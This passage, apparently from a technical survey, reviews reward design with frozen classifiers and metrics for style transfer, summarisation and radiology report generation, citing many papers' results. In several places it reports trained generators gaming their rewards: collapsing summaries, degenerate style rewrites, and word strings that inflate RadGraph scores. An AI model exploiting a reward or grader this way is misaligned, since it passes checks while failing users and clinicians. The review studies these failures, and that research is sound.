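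Pang and Gimpel (2018) use a negative review sentence about "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word" in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*. The table shows how four invented attempts to make the sentence positive would fare.

| Attempt | Style loss | Cycle and content losses | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence unchanged | High | Low | Low |
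| "The food is wonderful." | Low | High | Low |
| "The host walked us table and left wonderful word." | Low | Low | High |
| "The host walked us to the table and wished us a lovely evening." | Low | Moderate | Low |

Each of the first three attempts has a high loss in only one column, so without that loss, training would not discourage that kind of failure. Even the good rewrite has a moderate cycle loss, because converting it back requires guessing that the host was originally silent rather than, for example, rude. A successful change of sentiment destroys some information, so reducing either the style loss or the cycle loss tends to increase the other.

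The loss terms can also improve each other's results. When Lee and colleagues removed the content loss, overlap with the input fell from 59.4 to 54.8 BLEU points, and the share of rewrites with the target sentiment also fell, from 91.3% to 87.2%. They did not test removing the other losses because earlier papers had already done so.

### Why accuracy alone was misleading

In 2018, the most common automatic test of a style-transfer system was the share of its rewrites that a pretrained classifier assigned to the target style. Pang and Gimpel tracked an earlier system through its training and showed that this test can favour a version that produces nonsense. After half a pass through the data, the system's accuracy was 87%, but it rewrote a sentence about a host as "the food is the best and the food is the". After seven and a half passes, the rewrite was still about the host, "the host that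 walked through to the table and are quite perfect!", but accuracy had fallen to 58%.

Pang and Gimpel therefore added two measures. One is the similarity between the averaged word vectors of the original and the rewrite, where 1 is the maximum. The other is perplexity, which is usually lower for more fluent text. They combined all three into one score:

score = cube root of [ (100 × accuracy − 63) × (100 × similarity − 71) × (97 − perplexity) ]

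A negative factor counts as zero, and another rule lowers the score if the perplexity is suspiciously low. Pang and Gimpel fitted the thresholds to human preferences between pairs of rewrites. The score matched human preferences on 258 of 300 pairs, although these may be the same pairs they used for the fitting.

They then added losses to the earlier system, which trains with discriminators and has no frozen style classifier. The table compares versions with roughly equal accuracy on Yelp reviews.

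| Training | Accuracy | Similarity | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 81.8% | 0.719 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| With cycle loss | 81.3% | 0.770 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| With cycle and language-model losses | 80.7% | 0.796 | 28.4 | 21.5 |
| With both, a paraphrase loss and extra discriminators | 81.8% | 0.805 | 29.0 | 22.8 |

The cycle loss nearly doubled the combined score, partly because of where the thresholds lie. The earlier system's similarity is only 0.9 points above the cut-off of 71, which makes its score very low. The human judgments are easier to interpret. People compared the earlier system with the version that added only the cycle loss, and judged that the cycle version kept the content better in 25.4% of cases and worse in 1.5%, with no difference in the rest.

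The language-model loss uses two frozen models, one for each style, as critics to keep the text fluent. It improved perplexity on Yelp with little downside. On a harder task, converting between sentences by Dickens and sentences from modern fiction, the cycle loss raised content similarity from 0.728 to 0.781 but made the text less fluent, increasing perplexity from 22.3 to 49.9.

Overlap with human rewrites is also an unreliable measure. On 1,000 Yelp sentences, the unchanged input scored 31.4 BLEU, while the best system in the comparison scored 22.5. Changing a review's sentiment often takes only a word or two, so the unchanged input already matches most of a human rewrite.

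### Cycle consistency with a frozen style classifier

In *Self-supervised Text Style Transfer Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, La Quatra, Gallipoli and Cagliero (2024) applied the CycleGAN design to modern language models. They also added a frozen style classifier based on the language model BERT, because the discriminators enforce the target style only weakly.

They tested it on Yelp sentiment and on GYAFC, a collection of informal and formal sentences from Yahoo Answers about either family and relationships or music and entertainment. GYAFC contains matched pairs, but the training ignored the matching. They averaged the results over five generators, trained with and without the frozen classifier:

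| Test set | Target style reached, without classifier | Target style reached, with classifier | BLEU without | BLEU with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 75.8% | 76.3% | 55.3 | 54.9 |
| GYAFC family | 45.5% | 49.5% | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| GYAFC music | 42.9% | 50.8% | 41.8 | 42.8 |

The classifier improved formality transfer without making the content less faithful to the original, but it barely improved sentiment transfer. La Quatra and colleagues suggest that the system already handled sentiment well and that Yelp's larger training set left less room for improvement.

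As in Lee and colleagues' evaluation, the classifier used to measure these accuracies has the same architecture and training data as the one in the loss. To check for shared mistakes, La Quatra and colleagues also measured accuracy with TextCNN, a different kind of classifier. For their best system on each dataset, the two accuracies differed by at most 1.4 points, which suggests that the generator had not merely learned to exploit BERT's errors. But for one earlier system on the family data, accuracy was 92.9% with the BERT classifier and 47.7% with TextCNN. Each classifier labels about nine in ten human sentences correctly, so a style accuracy from a single classifier can be far off on generated text even when that classifier is accurate on human text.

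Their experiments also produced examples of both extremes, in two variants that had no style classifier and measured consistency on the generator's internal vectors instead of the words. The first compared the average vectors of the input and the rewrite. On Yelp it mostly copied its input, scoring 58.6 BLEU with 1.6% of outputs in the target style. The second compared token vectors before and after the round trip. It produced nearly the same sentence for every input, scoring 0.7 BLEU with 99.7% of outputs in the target style. Neither system was useful, yet the first beat the standard version on BLEU and the second beat it on style accuracy.

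La Quatra and colleagues compared their system with Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it an instruction and up to ten examples but no further training. Twelve volunteers rated style, content and fluency from 1 to 5, and a rewrite counted as successful if it got at least 4 on all three. The table gives Llama 2's automatic scores for the number of examples that worked best overall, but the human ratings may come from a different setting.

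| Test set and system | BLEU | Target style, by classifier | Style, by people | Content, by people | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, cycle system | 56.5 | 75.1% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 80.0% |
| Yelp, Llama 2 | 53.4 | 84.8% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 64.5% |
| GYAFC family, cycle system | 45.4 | 59.5% | 3.5 | 4.9 | 55.0% |
| GYAFC family, Llama 2 | 36.8 | 87.5% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 73.0% |
| GYAFC music, cycle system | 45.6 | 70.5% | 4.1 | 4.8 | 74.4% |
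| GYAFC music, Llama 2 | 40.1 | 94.1% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 63.0% |

The cycle system kept more of the content on all three sets, and Llama 2 got higher style accuracy. Llama 2 also had a higher geometric mean of BLEU and accuracy on every set, but people judged the cycle system successful more often on two of the three. On Yelp they also preferred the cycle system's style, although the classifier favoured Llama 2's. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

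### Controlling the degree of a style

More recent work asks for a degree of style, such as a three-star instead of a one-star review. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, began by having GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, rewrite texts at each level. A classifier checked the results, and they discarded a source text if ten attempts had failed. They trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-large, on the surviving pairs and then refined it with PPO, using the reward

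reward = 0.5 × style of the whole text + 0.3 × typical vocabulary + 0.2 × consistency with the source

For sentiment, the first term is the probability that a frozen classifier assigns to the requested star rating. For readability, the first term depends on the Flesch score, a fixed formula based on words per sentence and syllables per word. The vocabulary term compares the output's word frequencies with those of human texts at each level.

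The consistency term finds the most similar source word for each word of the output and averages the similarities. It therefore penalises additions but not omissions. A rewrite can drop half of the review without penalty if every remaining word resembles one in the source.

Gu and colleagues measured how far the output was from the requested level, and how much of its wording matched the source (ROUGE-L).

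| System | Error in stars (Yelp) | Overlap (Yelp) | Error in Flesch points (news) | Overlap (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.306 | 47.6 | 15.4 | 59.3 |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 0.223 | 45.2 | 8.8 | 60.5 |
| Then PPO with all three rewards | 0.219 | 47.8 | 5.9 | 58.3 |

For sentiment, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the filtered training pairs, and PPO mainly restored some overlap with the source. For readability, PPO cut the error by a third but reduced overlap slightly.

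The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is uneven. To produce the training pairs, it was given a target Flesch score and a description of suitable words and sentences, but as a competitor it was told only to rewrite the text for a given level. The main results include no human ratings, and the Flesch formula is both the reward and an evaluation metric. In one of the paper's examples, a review recommends ordering a pitcher of beer, and the college-level version raises the reading level but changes the advice by calling it "imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager".

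### Entailment as a reward for summaries

A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text would also accept the statement. An article about astronauts landing in Kazakhstan entails "the astronauts have returned to Earth" but not "the astronauts have landed in Florida". Entailment classifiers learn to make this judgment from labelled pairs of texts, and they can check a summary against its article without needing a human-written summary to compare it with.

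Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used such a classifier as a frozen critic. Their generator, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, first learned to summarise from BBC articles in the XSum dataset, where the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. They then continued with policy gradients. Each finished summary earns

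reward = (1 − α) × ln P(article entails summary) − α × KL penalty

The entailment classifier protects factual consistency, and the KL penalty is supposed to protect everything else.

XSum suits this experiment because its reference summaries are unreliable. Each is the opening sentence of a news article, which often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a generator that imitates these summaries learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.2 and another with α = 0.1 and more random sampling. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per system.

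| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, by classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, by people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters, by people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, by people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
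| Share of its words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

Human judges found the weak-penalty version's summaries supported about twice as often as the original generator's, and more than twice as often as the BBC's own opening sentences (23.6%). The reward also worked better than using the same classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, which raised the share judged supported to only 31.3%.

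The classifier is much more lenient than people, and its 94.7% is not independent evidence because it is also the critic. But its score was already 37 points above the human figure before reinforcement learning, and 38 and 44 points above it afterwards, so most of the gap comes from the classifier's original leniency. In the weak-penalty version, a majority of raters judged 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported, and 28 of those contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so further training against it could not have removed them.

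### The cost in detail

A generator can avoid unsupported details by leaving details out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the generator had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one.

For the large model, this seems to have been a reasonable trade-off. People found that the shorter summaries covered the important points better, and the generator did not copy long passages. But a 220-million-parameter version collapsed, getting its reward by writing summaries half as long as the reference ones. Both models had the same KL penalty, so the penalty alone does not reliably prevent this. Roit and colleagues suspect that a small reference model is worse at recognising an uninformative summary.

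Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, also found in early tests that using a metric's score directly as the reward often made smaller models lose the ability to summarise, so they used DPO instead. The generator produces two similar summaries of the same text, and two automatic metrics score them, one based on similarity of meaning and the other on entailment. The pair enters the training data only if both metrics score the same summary higher. This rule excluded between 27% and 37% of pairs.

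They evaluated the results with AlignScore, an entailment-based metric that took no part in the training, and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of summaries before and after it. On XSum, the older and weaker generators gained most:

| Generator | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New summary preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
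| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7 billion parameters) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

Training on a single metric sometimes lowered AlignScore. With one way of choosing pairs, training GPT-J on the entailment metric alone lowered its score from 59.7 to 54.1, while training on both metrics with the agreement filter raised it to 70.9. Combining two metrics with different weaknesses therefore makes the consistency signal more reliable, but it does not stop the text from becoming less informative, because neither metric rewards detail.

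The judge's stated reasons confirm this. It preferred the earlier summaries because they were more detailed, while the new ones left details out to avoid errors. Ye and colleagues call some of those details unnecessary, and a model judge may be biased toward longer text. Still, the trade-off looks worse for the stronger generators. BART became much more consistent with no apparent loss of quality, whereas DeepSeek gained 0.7 points and lost most comparisons.

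### Rewarding information as well as consistency

The newest evidence suggests that a second reward can ease this trade-off. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a model to read a scientific paper in pieces while keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. At the end, another model has to answer multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. The generator gets a reward for correct answers, plus two from a frozen language model that acts as critic:

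sufficiency = ln P(answer | summary) − ln P(answer | no summary)

consistency = ln P(summary | source) − ln P(summary | no source)

The source here is the previous summary together with the new piece of text, and the sufficiency and consistency rewards are both averaged per token. If the summary raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the sufficiency reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A generator trained only for sufficiency could produce plausible but invented text that points to the right answer. An invented claim adds nothing to the consistency reward, because it is no more probable with the source than without it.

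Jeong and colleagues also tested the method on conversations, where the summary tracks a user's goals and preferences. In the table, a question score of 0 means random guessing. A separate language model counted the claims that the source supported or contradicted.

| Rewards | Question score (papers) | Supported claims (papers) | Contradicted (papers) | Supported claims (chats) | Contradicted (chats) |
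|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 54.4 | 47.3 | 0.65% | 23.1 | 7.04% |
| Task and sufficiency | 51.5 | 49.9 | 0.56% | 22.0 | 6.48% |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 50.3 | 63.4 | 0.78% | 20.5 | 10.53% |
| All three | 66.4 | 54.0 | 1.06% | 40.3 | 4.27% |

In the chats, the full combination produced nearly twice as many supported claims as any other, and the fewest contradictions. With papers, it gave by far the best answers, but contradictions were rare in every version and slightly more common in this one. The consistency reward must therefore have helped there in some way besides preventing false statements, perhaps by carrying earlier information forward. The version without the task reward included the most supported claims about papers but gave the worst answers, so a summary can be faithful and detailed yet omit what its reader needs.

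Jeong and colleagues got their best result by fading out both of the critic's rewards between 45% and 60% of the way through training, leaving only the task reward. When they kept the critic's rewards at full strength to the end, the question score was 57.1 instead of 66.4.

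## Classifier rewards for chest X-ray reports

Each X-ray in a collection such as MIMIC-CXR comes with a radiologist's report. A frozen classifier can label both that report and the generated one, and the reward can measure how well the two sets of labels agree. Several groups trained report generators this way in 2025 and 2026, and their results partly contradict each other.

### From a report to a reward

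Most of these systems use the classifier that Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained in *CheXbert*. It assigns 14 labels to a report: one for "no finding", one for medical devices, and 12 for abnormalities such as pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). It marks each label except "no finding" as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

Smit and colleagues first trained CheXbert on the output of an older rule-based program, the CheXpert labeler, and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, along with copies of those reports translated into German and back. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert's average score for agreement with a radiologist's labels was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rule-based program and 0.805 for a second radiologist. CheXbert's score varied widely by condition, from 0.940 for collapsed lung tissue to 0.741 for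 lung opacity and 0.534 for "pleural other", a catch-all for rarer problems of the lining around the lungs. CheXbert is fast enough to use in training, since it labelled 190,460 reports in 18 minutes on one graphics card.

The reward is usually the F1 score, which for a single report is

F1 = 2 × findings in both reports / (findings in the generated report + findings in the radiologist's report)

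Suppose the radiologist reports an effusion and an opacity, and the generator reports an effusion and cardiomegaly. Each report lists two findings, and one finding appears in both, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

The labels don't record a finding's side, size or change since the last scan. Suppose the radiologist describes a large left effusion and a right opacity, and the generator describes a small right effusion and a left opacity. Both reports get the labels "effusion" and "opacity", so F1 is 1, although a doctor who relied on the generated report might drain the wrong side. Most F1 calculations also treat "negative" and "not mentioned" alike, so a generator can leave out "no pneumothorax" without lowering its F1.

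F1 figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation via Hybrid Natural Language and Clinical* (2026) counts an uncertain finding as positive, while other studies count it as absent. The averaging method matters even more. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) report a CheXbert F1 of 57.0% for one generator when they pool all findings, and 33.4% when they compute F1 for each label and average the results. The second method gives rare findings as much influence as common ones.

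### DEER

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, built a system called DEER around this reward:

reward = CheXbert F1 + γ × BLEU-2

BLEU-2 measures the overlap in words and word pairs with the radiologist's report. A generator with 3 billion parameters first learned to imitate radiologists' reports, then trained with GRPO, which compared eight reports for each X-ray. γ was 0 in the first phase, so only the labels counted toward the reward, and 0.25 in the second, to repair the wording.

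| Reward | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on the F1 reward alone halved the overlap with radiologists' wording, and the second phase restored it. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start hurts clinical accuracy, but a difference of 0.006 without error margins is weak evidence.

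They also use CheXbert to give some words more credit than others, because most of a report consists of stock phrases. CheXbert computes a raw score for each finding in the radiologist's report, based on the generated text. Lu and colleagues add up these scores and calculate how strongly the sum responds to a small change in each token's vector. If A is the report's advantage and s the size of that response, then

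token advantage = A × (1 + s)

The generator and CheXbert have different tokenisers, so each of the generator's tokens takes its s from the CheXbert tokens it overlaps.

In a test on a sample of 10,000 generated reports, masking the 10% of tokens with the highest weights changed CheXbert's labels 32.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% for random tokens and 25.6% for tokens chosen because they were distinctive within their group of reports. The weights therefore identify words that affect CheXbert's labels, but the test did not measure whether the same words matter to a radiologist.

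The formula has a weakness because s has a size but no direction. Suppose a report wrongly states "no effusion" but is otherwise the best of its group. The word "no" probably has a strong effect on the effusion score, so it gets a high weight, and because A is positive, training reinforces the mistake more than the neutral words around it. The weights that Hu, Zhu and colleagues took from a general reward model do include direction.

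DEER's third component selects the training data. For each X-ray, the generator writes ten drafts, and CheXbert labels them. A finding that appears in five of the ten adds 0.5 to the X-ray's diversity score, while one that appears in all or none adds nothing. X-rays with high scores are more likely to enter the training set. Selection reduced the share of groups with equal rewards, which give GRPO no training signal, from 35.5% to 16.9%.

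DEER reached an F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR with a fifth of the reinforcement-learning data, the same as with all of it. The table also includes two measures that were not part of the reward. GREEN uses a language model to weigh matching findings against clinically significant errors, including errors of location and severity. RadGraph F1 compares the anatomical parts and observations named in the generated report, and the relations between them, with those in the reference report.

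| Training | Data used | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 100% | 0.503 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| With token weights | 100% | 0.519 | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Plain GRPO | 20% | 0.520 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| DEER (weights and selection) | 20% | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

The token weights look useful, since with all the data they improved every measure except recall, which was unchanged. The data saving is less convincing. DEER with a fifth of the data ties for the best CheXbert F1 but has the lowest GREEN and RadGraph scores of the four. Plain GRPO's F1 also fell by only 0.005 with a fifth of the data, so most of the saving seems to come from redundancy in MIMIC-CXR rather than from how the data was selected.

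DEER also made the generator name more findings. After imitation training, precision (the share of named findings that were right) was 0.441 and recall (the share of the radiologists' findings that the generator named) was 0.386. Recall divided by precision is roughly the number of findings the generator named for each one the radiologists named. This ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.25, so the generator went from reporting too few findings to reporting too many. Precision also rose, so the gain in F1 didn't come only from naming more findings.

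### Why the same reward collapsed elsewhere

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, rejected the F1 reward because training with it consistently collapsed at an early stage. They attribute the collapse to the reward's high variance, since four reports for the same X-ray often got very different F1 scores. They trained on BLEU-4 instead and reached an F1 of 0.506.

Rewarding word overlap improves diagnosis, possibly because BLEU-4 and F1 often favor the same reports. Guo and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, the two scores placed a report on the same side of its group's average in 75.6% of cases and ranked the same report best of the four in 61.9%. Afterwards, these figures were 80.5% and 78.2%. Part of that rise could come from groups in which the four reports had become nearly identical. Unlike the labels, BLEU also takes account of the words "left" and "right". In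 one of the paper's examples, the generator put a consolidation in the left lung before this training and correctly in the right lung afterwards.

The two systems differ in much more than the reward:

| | DEER | REVA-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 3 billion parameters, all trained | 7 billion parameters, trained mostly through small added matrices |
| Reward | CheXbert F1, then BLEU-2 as well | BLEU-4 |
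| Reports compared per X-ray | 8 | 4 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| X-rays for reinforcement learning | About 54,000 | 10,000 |
| Input | X-ray | X-ray and the diseases that an image classifier predicts |
| F1 before and after | 0.385, 0.516 | 0.474, 0.506 |
| Labels for the final F1 | CheXbert | Rule-based CheXpert labeler |

The last row means that 0.516 and 0.506 are not on the same scale, so DEER's lead of 0.010 tells us nothing.

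High variance does not fully explain the collapse, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. F1 scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as BLEU scores of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. Lu and colleagues even select X-rays whose rewards vary more. Training depends on whether the differences in reward reflect differences in quality. With few findings per report, F1 moves in large jumps, and one ambiguous phrase can lower it from 1 to 0.67. Averaging over many reports reduces this noise. If both batch sizes count X-rays, each DEER update uses 512 reports and each REVA-PO update uses 32, which makes the random error about four times larger in REVA-PO.

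But small batches can't be the only cause. Du and colleagues trained their RadHiera system with CheXbert-based rewards, using four reports per X-ray and a batch size of only 2, and reported steady gains. Their reward also included measures of language quality, which may have kept the text from degrading.

REVA-PO's training was also fragile with BLEU as the reward. When Guo and colleagues removed the KL penalty, rewards fell towards zero early on. When they kept the penalty but stopped periodically resetting the generator and its reference model to the best version so far, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. The F1 reward may therefore have led to failure only because the setup was already close to failing. Training on CheXbert F1 was stable in DEER but not in REVA-PO, and no one has yet settled why by running both rewards in both setups.

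### What a generator does with a narrow reward

Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards in the same setup, with an 8-billion-parameter generator. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two reports, GLEU measures word overlap much as BLEU does, and RadCliQ combines several measures, including RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 (pooled) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
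|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

The RadGraph reward improved only RadGraph F1. Reports shrank to less than half their length, and CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points, probably because F1 penalises every unmatched detail, so a generator can do well by stating only what is almost always true. The other three rewards improved RadGraph F1 more than the RadGraph reward did, perhaps partly because training used a strict version of the score and evaluation used one that gives partial credit.

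GLEU and BERTScore use no medical labels, yet they raised CheXbert F1 nearly as much as RadCliQ did. This supports Guo and colleagues' choice of BLEU and suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing whole reports with radiologists' reports, whichever measure is used.

Guo and colleagues found another way to inflate the RadGraph score. A string of medical words beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75, while a readable report with much the same content scored 0.50. BLEU ranked the two correctly, giving the string 0.03 and the report 0.17. Yet training on RadGraph F1 did no harm when Guo and colleagues tried it, and CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.480. They weighted their KL penalty roughly ten times as heavily as Gundersen and colleagues did, which may have kept the generator from producing such text.

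The wrong-lung problem calls for a reward that depends on where a finding is. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, have the generator list regions of the chest before it writes the report, giving the coordinates of a box for each region and describing what the box shows. A spatial reward measures how well the boxes overlap the correct ones, and a factual reward compares the descriptions with the reference using RadGraph F1.

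Each reward failed when used alone. With only the spatial reward, the generator drew good boxes but gave different regions identical findings. With only the factual reward, it attached correct findings to the wrong regions. Musinguzi and colleagues therefore made the second reward depend on the first:

reward = overlap + (factual score, if the overlap exceeds 0.25)

Overlap is defined as in the street-scene tests. A perfect description scores 0.2 in a box with an overlap of 0.2, and 1.6 in a box with an overlap of 0.6.

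| Rewards for the region list | RadGraph F1 | METEOR (word overlap) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 28.85 | 55.22 |
| Spatial only | 20.68 | 28.46 | 52.30 |
| Factual only | 20.27 | 26.87 | 54.27 |
| Both, with the condition | 23.73 | 32.25 | 55.25 |

On these measures, training with either reward alone gave worse results than training with neither, in runs that used a quarter of the training data. Musinguzi and colleagues print exactly the same scores for the factual-only version and for a version with both rewards and a threshold of 0, so it isn't clear which version produced them. The method needs training data with a description and a box for each region, which currently exists only for chest X-rays.

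### Rewarding agreement within the report

Du and colleagues reward agreement between the Findings section and the Impression, and an Impression that names no condition always passes that check. Whether a generator would benefit from leaving the Impression empty depends on the second reward, which compares it with the radiologist's:

Impression reward = sum over conditions of weight × (+1 if correctly named, −1 if missed, −1 if wrongly named)

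Suppose the radiologist's Impression names a pneumothorax and an effusion, with illustrative weights of 2 and 1. An empty generated Impression scores −3 for missing both and +1 for agreement, a total of −2. An Impression that names both scores 3, plus 1 for agreement if the Findings also mention both. The empty Impression therefore scores lower overall, even though it earns the agreement reward. It gets the highest possible total only when the radiologist's Impression also names no condition.

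The generator is rarely certain, however. If a condition is present with probability p and has weight w, naming it gives an average reward of w × (2p − 1), and leaving it out gives −w × p. Naming it is better whenever p is above one third. The weight cancels out, so this threshold is the same for a dangerous pneumothorax as for a minor finding. Du and colleagues intended the weights to reduce missed diagnoses of critical conditions. The weights make errors on those conditions count for more during training, but they don't lower the threshold for mentioning them. Penalizing misses more than false alarms would lower it.

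In practice, the generator did not learn to leave Impressions empty. Their CheXbert F1 rose from 0.332 after imitation training to 0.394 with all the rewards, which would be unlikely if many were wrongly empty. The rise in measured agreement from 0.747 to 0.851 is weaker evidence, because the same check served as the reward.

### Grading with the training critic

DEER has the same problem, since its reward and its main result both come from CheXbert. The result still has some value because the test patients were new and CheXbert compares each generated report with a radiologist's. The generator therefore needs information from the X-ray to trigger the right labels, and wording that made CheXbert detect an effusion in every report would lower precision. The higher F1 shows that the generator extracts more diagnostic information from the image, at least for these 14 labels. It doesn't show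 that the reports are readable, that their details are right, or that another reader would find the same conditions in them.

A second labeler can test the last point. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator, ARIVE, with rewards from CheXbert and RadGraph, plus one for locating anatomical regions. It also evaluates ARIVE with SRR-BERT, a labeler that distinguishes 55 conditions and was not part of the reward.

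| | CheXbert F1 | SRR-BERT F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIVE before these rewards | 0.550 | 0.501 | 0.320 |
| ARIVE after | 0.603 | 0.515 | 0.360 |
| PriorRG, a competing system | 0.537 | 0.511 | 0.352 |

ARIVE leads PriorRG by 0.066 with CheXbert's labels but by only 0.004 with SRR-BERT's, which is not statistically significant. The gain from the rewards also shrinks, from 0.053 to 0.014, though it remains significant. Part of the drop may be because SRR-BERT's labels are finer and so harder to get right. GREEN also improved, so the rewards seem to have produced a real improvement, though a smaller one than the gain measured with CheXbert.

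The critic used in training does not always give the model its highest score. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A frozen language model, which did not see the image, then judged whether the checklist supported a sentence from a report. The checklist model got a reward when that judgment matched the label derived from the report.

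Vosoughi and colleagues then scored the same saved checklists with both the training critic and MedGemma, a medical model not used in training. The score is 0 for verdicts that ignore the image and 100 for perfect ones. The measured gain was 3.8 points with the training critic and 7.0 with MedGemma. But during training, a program had put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned one as absent. When the checklists were rescored in that format, the gain rose to 6.0 with the training critic and fell to 3.1 with MedGemma. These changes differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), and a later analysis of new patients found a similar difference of 7.7 points.

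Most of the effect came from findings the checklist didn't mention. When a checklist omitted effusion and the sentence correctly reported none, one checking model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another 97%. CheXbert-based F1 handles such cases by a fixed convention, usually counting unmentioned findings as absent, and a different grader may score them differently.

On patients not seen in training, a simple rule that uses no language model measured a gain of 12.6 points, and MedGemma measured a gain of 11.8. The improvement from training against a frozen critic therefore also appeared under other graders. However, Vosoughi and colleagues could not rule out that MedGemma also rejected noticeably more sentences that were correct after training.

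### What radiologists found

Software produces all these grades, mostly by comparing reports with other reports, whereas radiologists can compare a report with the X-ray itself. Huang and colleagues had experts grade reports without telling them which system wrote each one, and describe ARIVE's reports as competitive with those of leading models. This is a weaker result than ARIVE's first place on every clinical measure they computed. In a separate test, reviewers found more faulty reports when they could also see ARIVE's region-by-region reasoning, but they took longer.

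Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, ran a more favourable test of a system called UniRG-CXR. Its reward combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, a similarity score based on CheXbert, and CheXprompt, which uses a language model to count clinical errors. The number of errors per report fell steadily during training with this reward, but fluctuated without a lasting fall when CheXprompt was left out of it. However, CheXprompt counted the errors in both cases.

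Four radiologists saw the current and previous X-rays and rated reports from UniRG-CXR, GPT-5, MedGemma and another medical system, MedVersa. They scored completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked false findings and omissions. UniRG-CXR got the highest ratings and had the fewest errors, though the radiologists agreed only moderately (0.54). The ratings show that a generator trained on a mixed reward can produce better reports than its competitors. They don't show how much of that lead is due to the reward, because the four systems also differ in size, training data and design.

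## Rebuilding the source from generated text

A reward based on CheXbert's labels cannot correct a report that puts fluid around the wrong lung. A reconstructor is stricter. It reads only the generated text and tries to rebuild the whole source, and the generator's reward is the similarity between the original and the rebuilt version:

reward = similarity( x, R(t) )

Here x is the source, t is the text and R is the reconstructor. To rebuild the X-ray, R has to draw the fluid on one side, and drawing it on the wrong side lowers the reward. Any detail of the source can affect the reward if the similarity measure responds to it.

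### Frozen and jointly trained reconstructors

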